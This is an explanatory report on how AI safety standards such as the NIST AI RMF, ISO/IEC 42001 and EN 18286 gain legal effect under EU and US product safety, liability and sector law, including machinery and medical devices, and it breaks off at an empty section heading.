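# How AI Safety Standards Fit into Product Safety Law, Liability and Sector Regulation

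## What AI safety standards are and how law can use them

An AI safety standard is a document that sets requirements, tests or procedures meant to make an AI system safe. Standards bodies, public institutes and groups of companies write these standards, and following one is voluntary unless a law requires it. Lawmakers still use them because a statute can require products to be safe but can hardly specify how to test each one. Judges use them because they need a benchmark for deciding whether a company was careful.

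Suppose a company makes warehouse robots steered by an AI system. An outside auditor has certified the company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. One of the robots misjudges where a worker is standing and crushes his hand. The worker sues, a safety regulator opens an inquiry, and the company shows both of them its certificate. The regulator wants to know whether the robot met the legal requirements for such machines, and the certificate helps with that only if the law gives the standard some legal effect. In court, the certificate is some evidence that the company took care, but the worker can counter it with other evidence, for instance that the auditor examined the company's procedures and never tested the robot. The certificate probably has some value, but how much depends on what the standard covers and what legal effect lawmakers have given it.

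### Who writes the standards

The main international AI standards come from a joint subcommittee of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), whose members are national standards bodies. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (the European Committees for Standardization and for Electrotechnical Standardization) set up a joint AI committee in 2021. When they write a standard at the European Commission's request to support an EU law, it is called a harmonised standard. The Commission has requested AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers, while experts from industry, academia and civil society draft the standards.

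In the United States the central body is NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that publishes guidance and measurement methods but does not regulate. A government testing centre inside NIST also writes guidance. In early 2025 NIST sought comments on the second draft of the centre's guidelines for managing the misuse of powerful models; the centre was then called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced in November that the centre was seeking comments on draft practices for measuring "uplift", roughly how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a new name for the same kind of system. It replaced "artificial intelligence" in federal usage under a September 2026 executive order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes.

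Professional and industry groups also write standards. In 2021, the IEEE, an association of engineers, published one on the transparency of autonomous systems, with five measurable levels of transparency for users, auditors and the public. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, praised its detail but pointed out that it doesn't tie the levels to a risk assessment, so companies get little help in deciding which level their products should reach.

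### Standards for products and standards for organisations

A test standard sets out how to examine a product and what result it must achieve. Pouget and Zuhdi give the example of a European Commission specification for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. The specification states how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which figures to record, and the thresholds the test must exceed. A test that falls below a threshold does not meet the standard, and anyone with the same data can confirm this.

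A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. An auditor checks that the company has a policy, has assigned responsibility for carrying it out, assesses its risks and keeps records. These processes help a company find hazards, but a company can have all of them in order and still sell a product that performs badly. The best-known American and international documents on AI, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, both deal with an organisation's processes.

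NIST released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, under a 2020 Act of Congress. The framework is voluntary, applies to any sector, and divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and accountability across the organisation. For a particular system, "map" means working out the context and the risks, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. The framework also lists the traits of a trustworthy system, which include reliability, safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness. It does not set a standard that systems must meet, and its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or industry guideline sets a limit, organisations should define a reasonable one themselves. The chapter advises halting development or deployment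 when a system presents unacceptable risk, but the organisation usually has to decide what is unacceptable. It also acknowledges that experts had not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk.

NIST added a supplement on generative AI to the framework in July 2024 and, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, began work in April 2026 on another for operators of critical infrastructure. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft's diagram still shows the same four functions.

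ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is closer to a checklist, and a company can obtain a certificate for it. The standard (ISO, *Information technology*, 2023) requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company must then assess and treat its AI risks, assess how its systems affect people and society, keep records, run internal audits and correct failures. Private firms such as BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV issue the certificates. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page describes the standard as a framework for developing AI products.

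Three features of the standard limit what a certificate can prove. The company draws the boundary of its management system, so a certificate may cover one division and leave out the one that built the robot. The company also sets the criteria for which risks are acceptable. And it may leave out safety measures on the standard's reference list if it records its reasons in a "statement of applicability". The drafters claim only that an organisation that conforms "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability". In the robot case, the worker's lawyer would want to read the scope, the risk criteria and the statement of applicability before deciding how much the certificate matters.

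Pouget and Zuhdi argued that AI standards lean towards process because most machine-learning systems cannot be checked like conventional software, which engineers break into simple parts and test first separately and then in combination. Engineers have to learn how machine-learning systems behave through extensive testing, and good results in familiar situations are a weak guide to new ones. The existing standard for safety-critical software, IEC 61508-3, recommended against using AI in such systems. When the European Commission's research centre assessed eight promising AI standards, it rated the maturity and detail of every one as middling or poor. This account dates from March 2024, and test methods have developed since. However, NIST's uplift practices were still a draft in November 2026, and they cover how to run an evaluation, which is some way from setting a threshold that a product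 must meet.

### Three bodies of law

Under product safety law, a maker must show that a product meets certain legal requirements before putting it on the market. This procedure is called conformity assessment. The maker assesses some products itself, but for others EU law requires a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state. The legal requirements tend to be broad. For example, the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and Pouget and Zuhdi note that the Act does not specify this further. Standards supply the detail. The maker's proof consists of test results, logs, technical files, certificates and audit reports, known together as compliance evidence.

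Liability law applies after harm, when an injured person asks a court for compensation. In a negligence claim, the worker must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused his injury. In a strict product liability claim, he must show that the robot was defective and that the defect hurt him, but not that anyone was careless. The certificate is evidence of good management, which bears directly on whether the company took care. But a well-run company can still ship a defective robot, and a test of the robot's behaviour around people would be better evidence of whether it was defective.

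Sector regulation works through an agency responsible for one industry, such as aviation, medical devices or road vehicles. The agency may approve products before sale, inspect companies afterwards and order changes when something goes wrong. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for aircraft software. Standards such as DO-178C require developers to document the software and trace its requirements throughout its life. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe can then audit the records, and a company that has not complied faces legal consequences. Such an agency has engineers who know the product, expertise that a court hearing one injury claim usually lacks.

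One robot can fall under more than one of these bodies of law. The maker may satisfy a regulator before sale and still lose to the worker in court, because the regulator checked the design against general requirements, while the court considers one accident.

### From evidence to binding rule

The legal effect of a standard depends on how the law uses it. From weakest to strongest, a standard can serve only as evidence, support an affirmative defence, raise a rebuttable presumption (the EU's presumption of conformity is a special form of this), or become part of a binding rule.

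In its weakest legal role, a standard is only evidence. The worker has to prove his whole case, and the company may offer its certificate as one fact among many. The court may find the company careless even if it followed the standard, or careful even if it did not. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary documents such as the NIST framework already have potential force in American negligence law, because courts judge companies by reasonable practice and not merely by what is common in the industry. Their example is a 1932 tugboat case rather than a ruling on an AI standard, so their argument is about how courts are likely to treat such standards.

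Compliance evidence can also help people harmed by AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, observed in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that these people often cannot tell what caused the harm, or even that an AI system was involved. Audits and disclosures can help them find out and decide whether to sue, while companies can use the same material to defend their processes. NTIA added that such material does not replace liability rules. In a comment to the agency, The Future Society warned that companies might commission outside audits to escape liability, which it called "liability-washing".

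An affirmative defence goes further. A statute might provide that a developer escapes liability if it followed a named standard and corrected faults when it found them. The company has to raise the defence and prove every condition, which requires good records from well before the accident. If the defence succeeds, the worker loses even if he has proved everything else his claim needs. If it fails, he still has to prove his claim.

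With a rebuttable presumption, once the company proves that it met the standard, the court presumes a further fact, such as that the company used reasonable care, unless the worker proves otherwise. This may change less than it seems to in an ordinary negligence case, because the worker had to prove carelessness anyway. A presumption matters more where the company would otherwise have to prove its own compliance, as it often must before a regulator.

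EU product safety law uses a rebuttable presumption called the presumption of conformity. If a product complies with a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because once the maker shows that it applied the standard, the authority has to disprove conformity. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and an annex to the standard matches its clauses to the articles of the law. A maker may meet the law some other way, but then it has to prove conformity without the presumption.

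ISO/IEC 42001 does not bring this benefit under the AI Act, even though CEN approved it unchanged as a European standard in March 2026. The Commission's position is that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and the Commission asked for a separate standard, EN 18286. The robot maker's certificate therefore does not change the burden of proof under the AI Act.

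A standard has the strongest legal effect when a legislature or agency incorporates it into a binding rule, which makes following it mandatory. To punish a company, the regulator then has to prove only that the company departed from the standard, not that the product was dangerous. However, a rule that names one edition can become outdated when the standards body publishes the next. This can happen quickly, as with the NIST framework, which already has a second version in draft.

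A stronger legal effect does not always give a company better protection. An affirmative defence can end a lawsuit, but a company that obeys a binding rule may have met only the legal minimum, and an injured person can often still argue that a careful company would have done more. Lawmakers who want to protect companies can create a safe harbour, a rule that shields anyone who meets stated conditions from a penalty or liability. It can take the form of a defence or a presumption. Few respondents to NTIA's consultation on AI accountability discussed safe harbours, and some of those who did doubted that AI companies should have such protection for harm their systems cause. Respondents showed more support for protecting researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

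In the United States, a company may also argue preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law, including injury claims. If preemption applies, the worker's state-law claim can fail without the court deciding whether the company was careful or the robot was defective.

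## The first EU standard for high-risk AI: EN 18286

EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems. On 14 October 2026 the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal, making it the first standard able to support a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Its main users are providers of high-risk AI systems. The Act defines a provider roughly as a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI that is a safety component in products such as machinery.

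### From request to citation

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. Member states must approve such requests. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), explains that once the standards bodies accept a request, technical committees draft the text. National delegations sit on these committees alongside groups representing small firms, consumers and social interests. The AI work went to CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21.

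By September 2024 the two bodies were reporting significant delays. The Commission then replaced its request with one that matched the final text of the Act. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), kept the same ten subjects and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks away. JTC 21 missed it, as those involved must have expected. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the Commission later reported problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

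In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which interested parties comment through their national standards bodies, and then a formal vote of the national members. The boards also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version.

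The shortcut disadvantages people who comment on a draft. If a trade union points out during the enquiry that the draft overlooks a risk to workers, the committee can normally correct the text before the vote, but under the shortcut the text could gain legal effect before it is corrected. CEN-CENELEC described the measures as exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

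EN 18286 was further along than most of the others, and its enquiry began in autumn 2025. It may not have needed the shortcut, because its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, when the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274. That was almost three and a half years after the first request.

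### How a cited standard works under the Act

For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) of the AI Act applies the presumption of conformity to the requirements of Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15), which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that followed the draft of EN 18286 in 2025, before the citation, gained no legal benefit at the time. Even now the benefit is partial, because the European Commission's *OJEU Citation EC Checklist* limits the presumption to requirements "actually covered by the harmonised standard".

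Besides rebutting the presumption, an authority can use Article 82 to order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" as a fallback, and a system that follows them gets the same presumption. The Commission can do this only if two conditions hold. First, the standards bodies must have refused its request, missed the deadline, departed from the request's terms, or dealt poorly with fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no harmonised standard on the point, with none expected within a reasonable period. A provider may depart from common specifications but must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

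JTC 21's missed deadline appears to satisfy the first condition. The second is harder to judge while the committee is still working. In its February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the European Commission said it was not planning common specifications "at this stage", though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

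Article 43 determines who checks the system. For most uses on the Act's list of high-risk purposes, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses the system itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against Section 2, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outside body has to review this before sale, whether or not the provider used a standard. Products such as machinery and medical devices follow the procedures of their own sector laws.

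The rule is different for biometric systems, which identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to show that the system meets Section 2. It needs a notified body if the standards do not exist or if it has applied them only in part. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can ask for the training data or further tests. Where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

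A complete set of standards would do more for a biometric company than shift the burden of proof, because it would let the company avoid an outside assessment. EN 18286 alone does not seem to be enough, since it leaves most of Section 2 to other standards. If the high-risk duties applied today, all biometric providers would probably need a notified body.

### What EN 18286 covers

The October 2025 draft defined quality as compliance with all of the AI Act's requirements that apply to providers. ISO/IEC 42001 has a different aim, and the European Commission rejected it for Article 17 partly because it defines "risk" differently from the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about the company's own goals. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company could manage its commercial risks well under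 the ISO definition and still neglect a danger to the people its system judges.

Article 17 lists thirteen elements that a provider's quality management system must contain, and the draft's headings followed that list closely. Its clauses covered the strategy for regulatory compliance, design and development, verification and validation, data management, monitoring after sale, reports of serious incidents, documentation, resources, and the responsibilities of managers and staff. An annex described how to consult people whose fundamental rights a system might affect. Two more annexes matched the draft to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and to ISO/IEC 42001, so that companies already using those standards could build on them.

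Annex ZA, which links the standard's clauses to the Act, is the most legally important part of the standard, and the Commission's request sets strict rules for it. The annex must identify any requirement that the standard covers only partly or not at all. A clause that only refers to another standard cannot be listed as covering the requirement that the other standard addresses. Where the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the annex must state that the Act's definition prevails. If the annex marks a provision "not covered", the provider must prove compliance with it another way.

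These rules matter a good deal for EN 18286 because it depends on other standards, and the draft devoted a whole annex to those relationships. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system described in Article 9. EN 18286 can require a company to have a risk management system and to assign people to run it, but the detailed method is in a separate standard, EN 18228. A provider therefore can't claim the benefit of Article 9 by pointing to a clause of EN 18286 that refers to EN 18228.

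Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it fully in the other standards, "particularly on the quality management system". The draft had clauses on documented information and on product documentation, which can specify what a company writes down, who approves it and how long it keeps it. But the documentation also has to demonstrate that the system meets Section 2, which requires test results. A quality management standard can require a company to record its accuracy tests, but it can't specify which tests to run on a hiring tool.

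Article 17, the main subject of EN 18286, is in Section 3 of the chapter, among the duties of providers, but Article 40(1) gives a presumption of conformity only for Section 2. The Commission's request also describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. On a literal reading, EN 18286 can therefore give a presumption for the part of Article 11 it covers, but not for Article 17.

The contrary argument is that it would be odd for the Commission to request, review and cite a standard on Article 17 if citation had no effect on that article. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with "especially Article 17". The Commission has also discussed ISO/IEC 42001's failure to satisfy Article 17 as a question of presumption. In practice, an authority would find it hard to argue that a company broke Article 17 by following a standard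 that the Commission had approved for that purpose. But the wording favours the literal reading, and a careful provider would keep enough evidence to prove compliance with Article 17 without a presumption. No court has decided the point, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

The mismatch probably comes from the way EU product law developed. Harmonised standards traditionally describe products, so Article 40(1) refers to AI systems that conform to a standard. A quality management system, however, belongs to a company. Similarly, one criterion in the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 had one clause on competence and another on resources, which would have been hard to leave out given what Article 17 requires.

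### A technical file with and without the standard

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must meet the high-risk requirements because the software is used in hiring. The software involves no biometrics, so the company assesses its own compliance. Its technical file must describe the system and how the company built it, the training data, the tests and their results, the human oversight arrangements, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring after sale. The file must also list the harmonised standards the company applied. If it applied none, the file must describe in detail how the company met the requirements of Section 2.

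The table compares the company's position with and without EN 18286, given the standards available in December 2026.

| Part of the Act | With EN 18286 | Without EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | Procedures and records arranged by the standard's clauses; strong evidence, and perhaps a presumption | The company's own procedures, with an explanation of how they meet each of the thirteen elements |
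| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A presumption for whatever Annex ZA covers | The same documents, but no presumption |
| Risk management (Article 9) | The company's own method and reasons | The same |
| Training data (Article 10) | The company's own checks for gaps and bias | The same |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | The company's own measures, test results and reasons for accepting them | The same |

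Suppose that, once the duties apply, an applicant complains that the software ranks older people lower, and a national authority asks for the file. If the company followed EN 18286, it can show who approved the software, when staff last reviewed it and how the company handles complaints. The authority would need a good reason to find fault with those procedures. But the complaint is about the training data and the results, and the company has to defend those with its own evidence, just as it would without the standard. Good records won't help much if they show that the company never tested the rankings by age.

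The standard still saves work. Without it, the company would have to design its own quality management system, perhaps by adapting ISO 9001 and filling the gaps, and persuade the authority that the system satisfies Article 17. Authorities in different countries might disagree about whether it does. A small company without a compliance department would probably benefit most from the standard.

### The missing standards and the new dates

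Three of the standards that would help this company most, which cover risk management, datasets, and accuracy and robustness, are still not in the Official Journal. When CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286, they described it as one of the first standards in a larger set that would also cover cybersecurity and logging.

The accuracy standard may not set a minimum level of accuracy. In its request, the Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which its maker designed it, and asks for specifications that require providers to choose, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics. Standards should set metrics and levels for particular kinds of system only "where justified". The hiring company might therefore learn from the standard how to measure and report its error rate, but not what rate is too high. The standard would then be closer to a test standard than EN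 18286 is, but would lack the fixed thresholds of the European specification for HIV tests.

The delay in preparing standards has already changed when the Act's high-risk duties apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products under sector laws. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. A recital attributes a burden "heavier than expected" to the "delayed preparation of standards" and the late arrival of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements.

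The standards are voluntary, so the Union could in principle have kept the original dates and let companies prove compliance in their own way. But legislators treated them as necessary in practice, so a private committee's slow progress postponed legal protection for job applicants and others by 16 months.

The new dates may still be tight. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. A standard that entered its enquiry in December 2026 and moved at the same speed would reach the Official Journal around the time the duties begin, leaving companies little time to apply it. Skipping the formal vote could save some months. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to extend or replace it if the work continues past that date.

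### Private drafters and public law

The Court of Justice of the EU held in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided in 2016, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, and that the Court can therefore interpret it. An Irish builder had sued a supplier over stone that swelled beneath a building in Dublin and damaged it. The dispute involved the European standard for such stone, which a private body had written. The Court stressed that the Commission initiates work on such standards, subjects it to "detailed monitoring" and decides whether to publish the reference. The reasoning suggests that a national court unsure what a clause in EN 18286 means could now ask the Court of Justice to interpret it.

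The judgment also limits how far a company can rely on a standard in a private dispute. The Court held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind a national court deciding whether the stone was fit for sale under Irish contract law. The AI Act's presumption likewise concerns the Act's requirements, and injured people have separate claims under the EU's product liability rules.

Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright. In March 2024, the Court ruled against the Commission in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), finding an overriding public interest in letting people read these standards because they form part of EU law. In its 2025 request for AI standards, the Commission acknowledges that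 the public may seek access to them on this basis. Standards sellers still sell EN 18286, but since October anyone has had a strong claim to obtain it from the Commission.

Neither case settled how open the drafting itself must be. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that JTC 21 worked in private and that large technology companies dominated it. The group wanted the Commission to ensure that the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings were published, much as the Commission's rules require for its own expert groups.

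The two sides describe the committee's membership differently. Euronews (2025) reported the group's count of 143 members, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society. The European Commission pointed to a survey that the committee's own inclusiveness group began in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The figures come from different sources and use different categories, and a total that combines academics, regulators and campaigners is weak evidence of how well civil society is represented. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

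The committee's membership matters more for this standard than for one on toys or gravel, because deciding how much bias to tolerate in a hiring tool, or whom to consult about its effects, is partly a question of values. Before the Act passed, Galvagna (2023) wrote in *Inclusive AI governance*, for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that standards bodies "seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy" for decisions about fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman likewise observed in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry in September 2025, that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

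In the letter, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, also challenged the Commission's account of its own role. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) had told the campaign group that it was "not responsible for the content they produce", which she found hard to reconcile with the Court's demand for detailed monitoring. The Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete and accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and reviewing the results. The seven officials who observe JTC 21 advise on the law but have no vote. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

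The Commission defended the committee's makeup by arguing that writing technical specifications requires people who know how AI companies build their systems, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its expert groups would exclude anyone working for a provider. It also argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling does not require their disclosure, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

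The argument about expertise is a good reason to let industry take part, but a weak reason to keep employers' names private. The argument about legal effect is correct but incomplete, because the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text follows the proper procedure and matches the law. The drafters make the choices that the law leaves open, and the public sees a draft only at the enquiry, when comments may come too late to change it.

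In a second letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. She closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission subjects standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions, which are not binding. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC because they are private organisations.

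## AI inside machinery, medical devices and other EU-regulated products

The EU had safety laws for machines, toys, lifts and medical devices long before it had one for AI. When a maker puts an AI system inside such a product, both the older law and the AI Act can apply. Without coordination, the maker might need two risk assessments, two technical files and two outside inspections for the same product. Annex I of the AI Act therefore divides the older laws into two lists, Section A and Section B.

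Both the AI Act and the older product law apply to products under Section A, which include toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. The AI system has to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and the maker proves this within the conformity assessment that the older law already requires. The older law also applies to products under Section B, but very little of the AI Act does. Section B began as a list of transport laws covering aircraft, cars, trains and ships' equipment. The AI requirements apply to these products only when the Commission writes them into the sector's own rules.

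Under both sections, an AI system inside a product is high-risk only if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and the older law requires an outside body to assess the product. In the warehouse robot, the vision system that stops the arm when a person comes near is clearly a safety component. Whether it is high-risk depends on whether machinery law requires an outside body to assess that kind of robot.

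The wording of each sector law determines how much of the AI Act carries over to Section B products. In aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it adopts new rules on AI safety components. It has no deadline, and it can adopt a weaker rule after considering a requirement. According to the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Section B laws are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements only "in due course".

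### Machinery moves to Section B

The Digital Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Its recitals cite possible overlap between the two laws, the specific nature of the machinery sector and the need for simpler rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement from the medical technology trade association, attributes the change to "sustained pressure from Germany".

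The terms for machinery are much stricter than those for aviation. The Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which lists the health and safety requirements that every machine must meet. It must do this through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and four duties of providers: running a quality management system, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act, and the additions must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties begin for other regulated products.

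If all this happens on time, the robot maker will follow one law instead of two, though the content will be much the same. It will prepare one technical file under the Machinery Regulation, and the authorities that already supervise machines will check it.

The law provides no fallback if the Commission is late. The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, so a delay would leave robots with only the requirements already in the Machinery Regulation. Parliament and the Council have two months to object, which they can extend by another two, and an objection from either would have the same effect. A delay would not be surprising, given how late the AI standards have been.

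Machinery also has no harmonised standards of its own for these future requirements, so the European Union added a temporary rule to Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation. Until the Commission cites machinery standards on high-risk AI or adopts common specifications, a machine's AI system that follows the relevant AI Act standards is presumed to conform to the AI requirements in Annex III. The robot maker can start working with the AI Act standards as they appear, without waiting for a machinery committee to write new ones. The benefit is small for now, because the Commission has cited only one AI Act standard, EN 18286, and has not yet added the requirements to Annex III.

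The temporary rule may eventually give EN 18286 a clearer legal effect for robots than for hiring software. Under the AI Act itself, it is doubtful whether following the standard creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. But Annex III of the Machinery Regulation will have to reflect Article 17, and the presumption for machinery covers whatever that annex requires of high-risk AI. A robot maker that follows EN 18286 should then have a presumption of conformity on quality management, while a provider of hiring software cannot be sure of one.

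### An AI diagnostic device under two laws

Suppose a company sells software that checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer. The software is a medical device, and in this example it belongs to a class that a notified body must assess. The Medical Devices Regulation is still in Section A, as is its sister law on in vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples such as blood. From August 2028 the software will therefore have to satisfy the AI Act as well as device law.

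Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets the company build the Act's tests, reports and documents into those that device law already requires, so it can keep one technical file. Article 17(3) lets it add the Act's quality management elements to its existing quality system. For example, the risk analysis that already covers a misread result or a software crash would also cover photographs from a type of phone missing from the training data. The Commission must publish guidelines on these provisions by 1 August 2027.

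One notified body can check a product against both device law and the AI Act. The company follows the assessment procedure in device law, and the notified body examines the AI Act's requirements as part of it, including the quality management system. The notified body can ask for the training data or further tests, as it can with biometric systems. The same procedure applies even if the product is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

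The notified body itself needs a new designation, however. Bodies that already assess Section A products may also assess the AI systems in them, provided that an authority has checked their independence and competence against the AI Act's criteria. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to one recital, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the duties for medical devices begin. A body that applied on the last day would have those six months to get its designation, and device makers could have to wait if the authorities were slow.

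To speed up designation, a body can apply once and be assessed once for both the AI Act and a sector law, but only if the sector law provides for such a procedure. A body that covers several Section A laws, such as those on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, needs to apply only once under the AI Act.

If the company lawfully sells at least one copy of its skin software before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the AI Act's requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This rule is ordinary for hardware but awkward for software that companies regularly retrain, because it could give them a reason to delay an improvement that would bring the whole product under the Act.

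### Where the medical device proposal stands

Medical devices may still follow machinery into Section B. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them there as part of a reform of both device regulations. The Parliament tried to make the move sooner through the Digital Omnibus, and voted for it by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to the trade news site Medical Device Network. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted both the AI Act and device law to keep applying to devices. The deal of 7 May followed the Council's position, so medical devices did not get a separate regime as machinery did.

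The separate reform of device law has continued since then. The Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), recorded that several national delegations supported limiting how far the AI Act applies to devices. Some of them wanted to strengthen the Commission's proposed powers to write AI requirements for the sector. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 8 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026) reports that the position would "streamline" the rules for devices that use AI. That word could mean the full move to Section B or something narrower.

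TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement issued the same day by the association of German testing and inspection companies, warned that the Council's position would lower safety requirements for AI. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), published in September as health ministers met, had already criticised a possible "Sektor-Exit" of medical devices from the AI Act. These warnings suggest that the Council has accepted at least a large part of the change.

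The Parliament has not yet adopted its position on the reform. Its public health committee approved revisions that largely keep the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The Council's June report gave early 2027 as the target for Parliament's vote. The two institutions negotiate after that, so medical devices remain in Section A for now and any change is unlikely before well into 2027.

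Meanwhile, companies have to plan for both outcomes. A notified body may have to apply by January 2028 for an AI Act designation that the reform could later make unnecessary. One observer quoted by Medical Device Network in the spring welcomed the move to Section B but expected a "disorderly transition" before companies saw any benefit.

The wording of the reform matters at least as much as its timing. In March, the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) published suggested amendments that reproduce a recital on moving medical devices out of the AI Act. Under that version, the Commission "may" set specific AI requirements for medical devices "where needed", taking into account the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The machinery rules, by contrast, oblige the Commission to add AI requirements by a deadline. If the final law on devices resembles the recital, diagnostic software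 could leave the AI Act with no guarantee that equivalent requirements will replace it.

### Other ways to avoid double work

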